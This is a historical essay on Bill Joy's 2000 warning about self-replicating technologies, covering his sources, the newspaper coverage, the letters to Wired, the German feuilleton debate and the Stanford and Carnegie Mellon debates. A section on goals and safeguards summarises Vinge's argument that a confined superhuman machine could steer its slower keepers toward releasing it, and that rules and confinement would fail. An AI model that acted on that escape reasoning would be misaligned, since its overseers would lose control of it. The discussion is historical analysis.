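Joy took from other people the idea that a millionfold increase in computing power would be enough to match the human brain. Moravec had estimated that a computer needs a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him ten trillion calculations a second. By the end of the 1990s, he estimated that a brain was about a million times as powerful as a personal computer.

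Nobody knew whether the rest of the brain works like the retina. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a workshop that Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, held on the subject in 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, and Vinge wrote that the gap might then be as large as a factor of ten billion. At eighteen months per doubling, a gap of a thousand takes fifteen years to close and a gap of ten billion takes about fifty, but Joy gives only one date.

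Joy also moves from computing power to intelligence in one sentence, saying that the coming advances in computing "seem to make it possible" to build an intelligent robot by 2030. He does not say where the software would come from. Moravec expected engineers to build robots with the abilities of reptiles first, then of mammals and primates, and finally of people. At a Stanford symposium in 2000, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec pointed out that Kurzweil preferred to reverse-engineer the brain. Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, so thinking machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

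Joy's own experience should have made him doubt the predicted date for intelligent machines. He writes that he had never felt he was designing such a machine, and that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. He took this as a reason to expect the future to go wrong, but it is at least as good a reason to expect intelligent machines to arrive late, as computer scientists soon told him in public.

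By the end of 2026, with four years left in Joy's forecast, AI systems could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Engineers had built these systems by training artificial neural networks on vast amounts of human writing in data centres full of silicon chips, without molecular electronics, brain scans or Moravec's succession of robots. The oldest guess was the closest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected an ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

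### Copies and improvements

Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species", because the robot could make "evolved copies of itself". The word "evolved" is as close as he comes to Good's intelligence explosion, an idea that was already decades old. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) finds it in a paper Good wrote in 1959. He also quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

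A machine that copies itself is a different problem from one that improves itself. Suppose a robot takes two years to build a copy. There will be two robots after two years and four after four years, all equally clever. Suppose instead that it spends the two years designing a successor that thinks twice as fast. The successor needs one year to design the next machine, which needs six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 4, any number of generations would fit into four years. In practice something would slow this down, because factories take time to make chips and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But a single machine in one laboratory could become dangerous by improving itself, without making any copies.

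Joy grouped robots with engineered organisms and molecular machines because all three could self-replicate, which he called their "dangerous amplifying factor". Robots fit this description worst, because a robot that copied itself would need mines, power stations and chip factories, while a germ needs only a host. Joy's fear of lone attackers also had little to do with Moravec's robots, which would displace people through ordinary commerce between large companies.

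An intelligent machine's software is the part that is easy to copy. Joy treated runaway copying on a network as little more than a nuisance, which was fair for the faulty messages and viruses he knew. He did not consider what an intelligent program might do if it could copy itself between computers. Vinge had at least suggested that large computer networks might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.

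### Goals and safeguards

A machine can also be dangerous because it follows its instructions exactly when its designers wanted something else. Joy does not make this argument. He mentions robots that escape their makers' ethical constraints, such as the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*. Those robots rebel, but a machine with badly specified goals could do harm without rebelling. Moravec came closer to the argument with his law-abiding companies that reinterpret the law, and Muehlhauser credits Good with seeing as early as 1959 that a superhuman machine would need human-friendly goals.

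Several earlier writers had considered how to keep such machines safe. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought human survival depended on building one early. Drexler, as Vinge summarizes him, proposed confining superhuman machines physically or restricting them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

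Vinge thought neither confinement nor rules would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about thirty-two seconds of the masters' time, and over many such years the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He thought competition would also defeat a ban, since a country that forbade the research would only ensure that someone else built such machines first.

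Joy could have used the argument that an intelligent machine cannot be confined. He does not mention it when he briefly dismisses shields against robots, and he proposes no way of his own to make such a machine safe. If nobody can confine it, relinquishment looks much more reasonable. But Vinge's point about competition counts directly against relinquishment, and Joy would have had to answer it.

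Joy mentions neither Good nor Vinge, though he had several chances to come across their arguments. Moravec had a copy of Vinge's paper on the web pages for his own book. Vinge thanks Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems, Joy's company, for discussing a draft, so at least one person at Sun knew the argument by 1993. "Dangers and Hopes", the part of *Engines of Creation* that Joy reread, opens with the chapter in which Drexler names thinking machines alongside assemblers as threats to life. Joy had owned the book since the mid-1980s, yet he writes that a realistic scenario for intelligent robots surprised him in 1998. When he describes the book in his essay, he mentions artificial intelligence only as something that would help to cure diseases.

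Comparing the texts can show what Joy borrowed, most of which he acknowledges, and what he left out, but not why he left it out. He may never have read Vinge, may have found the intelligence explosion implausible, or may have wanted one argument that covered three technologies. The comparison also can't show how his readers reacted.

Joy reports how a few people reacted before he published. He flew to Los Angeles to show Hillis the passages, and Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis had already said in Kurzweil's book that he would take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. He seems to have accepted much of the forecast without sharing Joy's alarm. Other people, whom Joy does not name, told him that his worries were "already old hat". Some of them were probably thinking of genetics, since they pointed him to the universities'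 bioethicists, but Hillis, at least, had heard about superhuman machines before the essay.

Ahuja wrote *Man and Machine* (2013) in his final year at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. He quotes Kaczynski on dependence on machines, taking the passage from what he calls Joy's "now famous article". He lists the article among works that warn of malicious or uncontrollable machines, but for the intelligence explosion he cites a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

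## Press reports and readers' letters in 2000

The Washington Post ran a story about Joy's essay on Sunday, 12 March 2000, the day before the April issue of *Wired* went on sale, and The New York Times followed on Monday. By Friday Joy had been on NPR, CNN, CNBC, Fox News, *Good Morning America*, Charlie Rose's interview programme and Canadian television, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, an item for Colorado readers about a local celebrity. Many people must have learned of his argument only through a reporter's summary, so it matters which parts of it the reporters included.

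### The first newspaper stories

Markoff, in the Times, gave each of the three technologies a sentence or two. He wrote that in robotics Joy feared superintelligent machines that could compete with people for resources. This is Moravec's argument, and Markoff named Moravec, Kurzweil and the historian George Dyson as others who had recently written about such possibilities. In genetics Joy feared the engineered "white plague", and in nanotechnology he feared the accidental or deliberate release of a tiny mechanism that copies itself.

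Markoff did not name Drexler. He wrote that Kurt Vonnegut had first suggested such a calamity in his 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which ice-nine, a substance that makes water crystallize into more of itself, freezes the oceans. Ice-nine is a fair image of runaway copying, but nobody designs it atom by atom and it has nothing to do with manufacturing. Markoff gave readers three authors to look up on thinking machines, but the only source he gave for nanotechnology was Vonnegut's novel.

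Markoff also asked two prominent technologists, Nathan Myhrvold and Hillis, for comment. Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied by e-mail that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, probably because change frightens them. They usually predict, he added, that the next generation of technology will be the really different and scary one. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such warnings in general, but it does not address Joy's claim that self-replication makes the new technologies different. The article quotes Hillis on how unusual Joy was, but not on Joy's argument.

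The Washington Post's coverage had a different emphasis. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) gave one sentence to robots that might exceed people in intelligence and much more space to self-copying plagues, mechanical or biological. He compared these plagues to the attacks that had recently shut down several large web sites. Joy told him the threat came from "rogue individuals", not rogue states. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop this, Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator and that its people were tool builders, then said he was trailing off.

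Joy told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Later writers did not mention that the comparison was Joy's own. The Times of London reported that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's letter, and *Wired* quoted this report in July as a sign of the essay's importance. In October, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, repeated the comparison for readers in Princeton. Some of the acclaim in the coverage probably repeated Joy's own description of his essay. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, a message to the extropians' mailing list, objected to the comparison within three days, having read the two newspaper stories but not yet the essay.

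Other reports emphasized the danger from machines. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with "supersmart machines" forcing mankind into extinction. On 17 March, the British technology news site The Register reported in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* that Joy was particularly worried about robots escaping human control. The article also explained grey goo, but confused the subject by calling self-replication a key goal of genetic engineering.

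The Register's writer recommended the essay but did not believe the part about robots. He doubted that a robotic world was possible in his readers' lifetimes, pointed to the "relative failure" of artificial intelligence, and wondered whether somebody might one day prove that a machine cannot be more intelligent than its inventor. IBM's Deep Blue was already evidence against so general a principle, since it had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, which none of its programmers could have done. But his doubt about the timing was common among people who knew computers, and it let readers admire the essay without being alarmed.

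Researchers later measured news coverage more systematically, but these early stories already show that the argument about superhuman machines reached a general audience in the first week, usually as a story about robots replacing people. Markoff, Garreau and The Register do not mention machines that improve themselves, which is unsurprising because Joy barely mentioned them.

Programmers also discussed the essay, and a thread on Slashdot, a news site popular with them, drew 408 comments. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000), Peter Trei, a software engineer at the security company RSA, urged people to take the essay seriously. He listed Joy's software and wrote that Joy was "not a nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, posted to Nettime, a mailing list for internet criticism, Cisler (2000) wrote that others had said the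 same things before, but thought the essay worth a look because Joy had written it. Both men recommended the essay at least as much for its author as for its argument, and Trei strongly disliked its conclusions.

### Who wrote to Wired

In July, *Wired* printed 85 letters about the essay in its *Rants & Raves* column. The letter writers included Nobel laureates, chief executives, an origami artist and a class of fourteen-year-olds from Piacenza, Italy. Thirty-four of them, or 40 percent, worked in computing, including three university computer scientists and people in marketing or technical writing at software and internet companies. Another 18 were writers, editors, artists or others in media and entertainment. Nine worked for campaigns, research institutes, government, churches or social services, eight were teachers, students or scholars in other fields, and seven worked in science, mathematics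 or medicine. The remaining nine included a corporate lawyer, a vice president at Morgan Stanley and someone who signed as "Evil Robot Master".

| What the letters discuss | Computing (34) | Everyone else (51) | All (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent machines, or merging with them | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Nanotechnology | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Genetics | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| None of the three in particular | 24 | 32 | 56 |
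| Accept relinquishment, at least in part | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Reject it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Take no clear position on it | 23 | 40 | 63 |

A letter that discusses two technologies counts under both. A few letters are hard to classify, such as two of the nine on nanotechnology that only joke about grey goo.

Two thirds of the letters do not discuss any particular technology. Their writers thank Joy for speaking up, scold him for doing so late, or worry about progress in general. These letters show that their writers had noticed the essay, but not which of Joy's arguments had made an impression on them. None of the 85 letters mentions Drexler or Moravec.

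Machines came up about twice as often as either of the other technologies, but few of the writers who discussed them were frightened. Five were content to merge with machines or give way to them. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that if machines one day transcended people, "so be it". At least five others thought the danger remote or imaginary. The Italian schoolchildren were among the few who were plainly anxious about technology taking people's place. Nobody mentioned machines that design better machines, not even Vinge, who had written about them for years.

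Only one writer, an Episcopal priest in Michigan named Charles Hoffacker, endorsed relinquishment more or less as Joy had proposed it. Six others accepted some part of it. David Isles, a mathematician at Tufts University, thought individuals could make a start, and recalled that Norbert Wiener had publicly refused in 1947 to help Boeing with missiles. Robert Baker of *The Village Voice* recommended the example of the Amish, who forbid technologies that threaten the community. Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which would give up only narrow, specified applications. He was the only one of the 34 people in computing to accept any version of the idea.

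Ten of the others in computing rejected Joy's proposal. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, argued that a ban would drive nanotechnology underground and leave everyone else unprepared when a secret laboratory succeeded. He thought enforcing it would take a worldwide police state and would work about as well as the war on drugs. Trei, who had told his fellow programmers to take Joy seriously, also objected to enforcement, calling the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter central control. Trevor Goldstein, an analyst at a futures institute, thought Joy had contradicted himself by writing that nobody can put ideas back in a box and then proposing to limit the pursuit of knowledge. That criticism is not quite fair, because Joy was proposing to stop early, before the ideas were out.

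### The technologists among them

The responses from well-known people in the computer industry are the best evidence that the essay reached beyond the futurist subculture. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of the software company Novell, expected people to change their behaviour once they could see a threat accurately. He imagined a better educated world, with a falling population by 2050 and more peaceful governments, in which the spread of such threats might be "effectively banned". Jim Gray of Microsoft Research was much gloomier, and wrote that some problems have no solution and that this might be one of them, since knowledge and technology would spread regardless. Jim Clark, who had founded Silicon Graphics and Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt a line of research. He preferred that enlightened people make the dangerous discoveries first, but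 still offered to help Joy.

Larry Smarr, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had helped organize the movement for education about nuclear war in the early 1980s, proposed a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for containing recombinant DNA experiments. Smarr thought that the risk had been very remote and the containment very expensive, but that the show of restraint had won public confidence and let the field flourish. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, disputed Joy's statement that technology has no brakes, saying he more often wondered where the gas pedals were. The computer-book publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke had been by a speech of Sir Joshua Reynolds.

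None of these six mentions robots or artificial intelligence. They had all come across the essay, and Smarr had passed it on, but their letters do not show whether the argument about superhuman machines had persuaded or even interested them. Gray comes closest to accepting that the danger is real, without saying which danger he means.

The two letters from people working on AI do discuss it, and both are dismissive. Richard Wallace, who had written a chat program called Alice, found it "slightly disingenuous" of Joy to name robotics as the next great threat when most people in the field were barely making a living. He did not want more regulation, or publicity that would make investors hesitate. Jim Davies, a graduate student in intelligent systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected to Joy's forecast of smart robots by 2030. He wrote that much of the best AI research did not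 need the full power of the computers of the day, and that the bottleneck was in understanding how intelligence works. (Davies's letter, in *Letters to the Editor*, is still on his web site.) His view was reasonable in 2000, but more computing power later turned out to help a great deal.

Rich Gold, a manager at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, was unusual in ranking all three technologies. He put nanotechnology thirty to fifty years away, found robots less worrying, and wanted people to treat genetic engineering as being about as dangerous as plutonium. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed that the real danger came from biotechnology, and added that Joy's article seemed more likely to build distrust than trust. Such readers were most persuaded by Joy's warnings about genetic engineering, which drew least on Drexler, Kurzweil or Moravec.

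### How far the letters can be trusted

*Wired* chose which letters to print, and it had a strong interest in making the response look large and distinguished. The editors called the printed letters a "sampling" and did not say how many they had received. In their introduction, they described an "overwhelming outpouring" and repeated the newspapers' praise. Virginia Postrel, a critic of the essay, wrote in *Joy, to the World* that the magazine had always had "a genius for publicity".

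Several of the writers were also close to Joy or to the magazine. Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Joy's company, argued that Joy's record of predictions was a reason to think harder about the issues. Kevin Kelly was *Wired*'s editor at large. Vinge refers in his letter to Kurzweil's phrase about the "granularity" of relinquishment, which suggests that he had seen Kurzweil's reply before it was printed or had discussed it with him. The editors may well have asked some of the famous writers to contribute, in which case those letters are weaker evidence that the essay had spread by itself.

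The letters also have a more ordinary bias, because people who read the essay and didn't care, or never read it, did not write in. The share of letter writers who worked in computing, 40 percent, therefore does not measure what share of people in computing cared. The ten-to-one ratio against relinquishment could partly reflect an editor's wish for a lively argument. The views missing from the letters are somewhat more informative. *Wired* printed almost no letters from engineers who accepted relinquishment or feared superhuman machines, and it had no obvious reason to leave them out.

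### "Zzzzzzz"

Joy was unimpressed by the industry's response. "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry," he told Chaudhry (2000) in *Valley to Bill Joy*, an early April Wired News article whose headline gave the Valley's reply as "Zzzzzzz". He thought ordinary people understood his point more easily. A week later in the Los Angeles Times, Piller (2000) reported much the same reaction in *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, writing that most industry leaders had behaved like a polite family whose ageing patriarch has started to act erratically.

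Neither article gives much evidence about the industry as a whole. Chaudhry quotes three researchers against Joy. Moravec, who said that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable", taught in Pittsburgh and was one of Joy's own sources. Merkle, who called relinquishment impossible and foolish, was a director of the Foresight Institute. John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve, said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. All three would have known the arguments without Joy, so their boredom is weak evidence of how engineers new to the arguments reacted. Piller names none of the leaders he describes.

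In August Joy published an article on the subject of his essay in the French newspaper *Libération*, and Dixon reported in October that Joy was giving talks or writing articles about it at least once a week. Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote in the trade publication HPCwire in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" (Karin, 2000). *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000) records that the media magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people in November because of the essay. Even so, Joy was still saying in April 2001 that the high-tech world had responded little.

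The letters are consistent with this. Joy wanted his colleagues to change what they worked on, or at least to say that they were worried, but they mostly responded with compliments and objections. The 85 letters include a few offers to do something, such as Clark's, and a plan by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to organize long-term studies, but no engineer writes that he has given up a project.

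### The debate in Germany

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), one of Germany's most influential dailies, printed a slightly shortened translation of the essay on 6 June 2000. It ran in the feuilleton, the paper's arts and ideas section.

The translation was part of a campaign by Frank Schirrmacher, one of the paper's publishers. Two weeks earlier Schirrmacher (2000), in *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*, had complained that European intellectuals were entering the new century in silence while people elsewhere were "busy programming our future". He began with Kurzweil's prediction that computers would exceed the human brain, and remarked that hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil's name. The manifesto does not mention Joy. Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, accordingly credited Kurzweil's book with waking up the feuilleton, and thought it sad that it had taken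 that book to do it.

Schirrmacher kept the subject in the paper all summer. The paper printed part of the human genome sequence across six pages, which Hermes (2000), in *Avantgarde spielen*, mocked in the left-wing weekly Jungle World as a kind of sound poem. On 1 August Schirrmacher published an account of a trip to Dallas, where he had been looking for reassurance. In *Beyond 2001* (2000) he says he was pleased to find a thirty-page rejoinder to Joy by Robert Freitas, full of calculations. He explains that the calculations cover how to detect and stop runaway nanorobots but do not settle whether anyone could build them. He ended by admitting that the outlandish hopes and fears of people like Joy and Kurzweil were "barely understood" in Germany.

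Some German critics summarized Joy's argument inexactly. In the review *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens*, Brödner (2001), a researcher on work and technology in Gelsenkirchen, describes Joy as fearing the uncontrolled multiplication of superintelligent molecular computers. This combines Drexler's replicators with Moravec's robots, which is not quite what Joy wrote, though he invites the reading by treating all three technologies as self-replicating. The sociologist Jost Halfmann does something similar in *Schlecht geträumt?*, an essay on *Die Darwin AG*, the 2001 book that collected the debate. He describes nanorobots competing with people, and says Joy expected machines to match the brain in about 2020, which was Kurzweil's date.

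Brödner objected mainly to the forecast. He argued that faster hardware does not by itself produce intelligence, and that a computer that plays chess or turns speech into text does not understand a word. He called Joy's demand a completely exaggerated panic reaction. He was most angry that the FAZ had given prophets of salvation and doom so much space without printing an adequate reply, when critics of AI had been making serious arguments for decades.

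Halfmann was more interested in Joy's picture of society. He argued that people have succeeded as a species because they live in societies, and that a new technology has to get past markets, laws and moral standards before it spreads. Robots would have to get past them too, and copying themselves quickly would not be enough. This is a sensible reply to the grey goo scenario if the goo has to be sold before it can spread, but not if it escapes. It is a weaker reply to Moravec, whose robots displace people because they do so well in the market, which leaves only law and morals to stop them.

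In 2004 the German technology assessment specialists Fleischer, Decker and Fiedeler wrote in *Große Aufmerksamkeit für kleine Welten* that Joy's article had done much to set off the critical discussion of nanotechnology in the feuilletons. They thought it helped that nobody could easily suspect Sun's chief scientist, or *Wired*, of blind hostility to technology.

Politicians seem to have worried more about fear of replicators than about the replicators themselves. Coenen, who worked at the German parliament's technology assessment office, wrote in *Nanofuturismus* (2004) that the essay and the campaigns that followed it raised concern that a moratorium might stop nanotechnology, or that the public might reject it. In May 2004 members of both the government and opposition parties were warning that futuristic horror stories could endanger the field. The parliament had commissioned a large study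 of nanotechnology in 2001, at the suggestion of the liberal Free Democrats, and the research ministry ordered three more in 2002, on nanotechnology's economic potential, its effects on sustainability and its uses in health. Fleischer and colleagues describe the ministry's work as happening in the course of the Joy debate, without saying that Joy caused it.

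## Two public debates with computer scientists

Established computer scientists answered Joy in public at two events in 2000, a symposium at Stanford University on 1 April and a conference at Carnegie Mellon University on 19 October. Joy spoke at both, though only on tape at Carnegie Mellon.

### The Stanford symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized the Stanford event to ask whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The other panelists were Merkle, Kelly, Koza and the radio astronomer Frank Drake, who talked mostly about the search for extraterrestrials. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, an attendee's report, puts the crowd at 700 to 800.

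The event was announced as a response to Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, with an assurance that these were not "the works of crackpots". Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Joy's essay was not the reason for the event, and only a covering note by Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute mentions it. She expected a large press turnout and perhaps some heat, and asked Foresight's friends to help keep the tone friendly, so some of the audience had known the arguments for years. *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, Callison-Burch's announcement of the event on Slashdot, drew 326 comments, so programmers outside Foresight's circle were interested too.

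The written record consists of a partial transcript and attendees' recollections, which are the main source for what Holland, Koza and Merkle argued. A webcaster released recordings of the debate in instalments that June, and Stanford's television channel sold videotapes, according to *spiritual robots replace us?* (2000), a notice to a humanities discussion list. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, though one of Foresight's directors was on the panel.

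### How soon machines would match people

Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy expected machines to match people within a few decades, and Joy had given 2030 as his date. Holland and Koza thought it would take much longer.

Holland objected that researchers had no good theory of intelligence and that faster hardware would not give them one. He compared the problem to fusion power, where five decades of work and billions of dollars had not brought success because, he thought, the theory was too weak. Kurzweil had told the audience that something like Moore's law also applied to software. When Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

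Hofstadter then turned to Joy for his knowledge of operating systems. Wired News reported that Joy answered, "The size seems to be Moore's Law. Its function is fixed", and that the crowd howled. Damien Broderick, who had missed the event, asked the extropians' mailing list why this was funny. Jeff Davis, who had been there, recalled the answer as "A bigger pile of the same crap" and took it for a dig at Microsoft. The joke was awkward for Joy because his own forecast took the software for granted.

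Holland had not changed his mind three years later. In an article carried by Energy Daily, he explained that nobody knew how to select for intelligence in a machine. A genetic algorithm, the method used in his field, makes many varied copies of a program and keeps the ones that do best on some test. Human ancestors faced a test of survival, and intelligence was just one of the traits that helped them pass it. Nobody knew what test would produce it in a program. *Selecting for Intelligence* (2003), a post on the blog Thinking as a Hobby, took him to mean that human-level AI was possible but a long way off. Holland was right that researchers needed a test, but they later found a very useful one, predicting the next word of human writing, without the theory.

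Koza had used genetic programming, his method of breeding programs by variation and selection, to imitate small pieces of human perception or thought, each equal to perhaps a second of brain activity. He found that each took about 10^15 operations. In a message to the extropians' list, Robert Bradbury quotes a listener who called this amount a "brain second". A computer doing a hundred million operations a second would need 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to do that many.

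This objection was weaker than it sounded. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it is a hundred times as fast as Moravec had estimated, but computers would make up that difference in fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years at one doubling every eighteen months. Billy Brown, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers were already building a machine of that speed for about $100 million. In addition, Koza's figure was the amount of computation needed to find a program by trial and error. Once someone has found the program, anyone can copy it, and running it may take far less computation than the search did. Kurzweil made this point at the symposium, using his own speech-recognition software as the example.

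Someone asked whether a thinking program from the future could run on the computers of 2000, only slowly. Kurzweil and Moravec thought those computers had too little speed and memory. Brown argued on the list that a mind a million times slower than a person's would be useless (an hour's thought would take it 114 years). Yudkowsky replied that it would be very useful because it could still rewrite its own source code. The attendees did not report anyone on stage making that argument.

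### Whether to stop

Joy argued for relinquishment, and one listener thought Koza partly supported him. Merkle and Moravec argued against it, with help from Kurzweil.

Listeners came away with different ideas of what Joy feared. One heard mainly about pathogens that a madman could engineer in a basement, and about medieval armies catapulting plague victims over city walls. But the attendee who had driven 250 miles thought Joy worried most about the mindlessness of silicon machines, which might process vast amounts of information but had no values to guide them. That worry is closer than anything in Joy's essay to the argument that a machine with badly chosen goals is dangerous. Joy may have developed his thinking since he wrote the essay, or the listener may have reported a better argument than the one Joy made.

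Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", since even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He thought society would develop defences, as it had against people who misuse dynamite. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but he expected a thousand times as many people to work against it as had made it. He added that the knowledge of how to make dynamite copies itself through books, though Joy feared a different kind of copying.

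Merkle's technical answer to grey goo was the broadcast architecture. Unlike a bacterium, which carries all the instructions for copying itself, Merkle's replicators would carry very few and would depend on an outside computer to transmit each step. They would stop copying themselves if the transmission stopped. The design would also be cheaper. Billy Brown told the extropians' list that one version of it was a strategy for building the first assemblers. Hardly anyone in the hall raised a hand when Merkle asked who had heard of the idea, so most of the audience probably did not follow nanotechnology closely.

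The broadcast architecture is a good safeguard against accidents, because a replicator that drifts away from its transmitter can do very little. But as one listener objected, anyone who can broadcast instructions can also broadcast bad ones. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could also build replicators that carried their own instructions, which was the case Joy worried about. He asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and according to the attendee's report, Merkle fudged the answer.

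Kelly's answer to the symposium's question was "no way". In *Spiritual Robots* (Kelly, 2000), the transcript of his talk, he argues that one species very rarely replaces another. He says that new species usually fit in among the old ones, and that extinctions come from comets or internal troubles. Moravec had used the marsupials of South America in his book to argue the opposite. Kelly expected machines to fill a million specialized roles, much as the calculator had become better than everyone at arithmetic without threatening anybody. That may be so, but his argument does not address a machine that is better than people at everything.

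Kelly was more interesting on control. He compared robots to teenagers, whom parents have to let go, and said that people should try to train technology "to be a good citizen". In his written version of the talk, he explains that this means instilling values in robots so they can make responsible decisions. Nobody else at Stanford seems to have come as close to proposing work on what goals machines would have. But Kelly offered no method. He also compared meeting an AI to meeting an extraterrestrial, which makes the teenager comparison a poor guide, since parents can bring up teenagers partly because teenagers are human.

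Late in the afternoon Kurzweil presented a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. This was only a slight exaggeration, since Joy had written in the essay that he might one day be morally obliged to stop. The audience laughed at Joy. Within half an hour Kurzweil conceded that pursuing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The attendee who recorded this thought Kurzweil meant it. It is the only concession in the reports of either event, and a small one, since it is consistent with fine-grained relinquishment.

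People crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour after he spoke, so some of the audience evidently remembered his message, although Davis wrote that they forgot it "the instant he finished speaking".

### Hofstadter's choice of speakers

Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he did not want to spend the afternoon on whether machines could think at all. Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy, taught across the bay at Berkeley and was an obvious candidate.

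Hofstadter had invited Holland and Koza as people who accepted that machines could in principle match people, so the panel's agreement on that point is no evidence of how many computer scientists thought so. The disagreement about dates is more informative. Holland and Koza had invented two of the best-known methods for getting programs to improve by selection, yet they thought Kurzweil and Moravec far too optimistic. Hofstadter's choices also left Joy nearly alone, with no ally from outside the technology world, which may partly explain the panel's lack of enthusiasm for relinquishment.

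### The Carnegie Mellon conference

The October conference marked the opening of a building named after Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. Its topic was whether computers would help or hinder "a good world in 2050". Joy's essay was more clearly on the agenda here than at Stanford, since the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in advance that the speakers would address some of his ideas.

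Joy appeared in a "synthetic interview", a set of taped remarks that a computer replays in response to questions, so he could restate his case but not answer his critics. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) quotes him asking, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" He also wanted some limits on the information available to individuals. According to newspaper excerpts in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Gelerntner, Joy face off*, Kurzweil replied that preventing Joy's apocalypse would mean stopping practically all technological development, and probably military-style control by the state.

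Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that neither Joy's dire consequences nor Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions would come to pass, because nobody would pay for them, "not because they are incorrect" (Reddy 2001, *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth*, the text of his talk). He quoted John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who had said in 1978 that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the breakthroughs coming before the project. Reddy saw neither the breakthroughs nor the money. In the year of his talk, the American medical research budget rose by $2.3 billion and the information technology research budget by $125 million, and venture capitalists wanted products they could sell soon.

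This is an odd reassurance because it holds only while funding is lacking. Private companies eventually spent far more on AI than Reddy thought society would.

Reddy expected some people to gain superhuman abilities instead. With thousands of software agents working for them, they would do a month's work in a day and form a "virtual nation of the techno-elite". He thought they would mostly live in peace with everyone else, but said the rare conflicts would be uneven, like those between settlers and Native Americans. Reddy presented this future as more likely than Joy's and did not seem very worried by it. But his techno-elite is uncomfortably close to the ruling elite in the Kaczynski passage that had first troubled Joy.

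Simon had reasons to be careful about dates. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In his closing talk at the conference, he told the audience that their task was to design the future, not to predict it.

About a week earlier, Byron Spice of the Post-Gazette had asked Simon whether he shared Joy's concerns, in an interview reprinted in *Machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work* (2016). Simon said the technologies could "cause enormous harm" and asked readers to imagine them in the hands of powerful people who thought they were "the hero race". He saw the danger in the people who might use the technologies. *A quote from Herb Simon* (Farber, 2003), circulated after his death, includes a passage in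 which he likewise called knowledge neutral, a source of power for good or ill.

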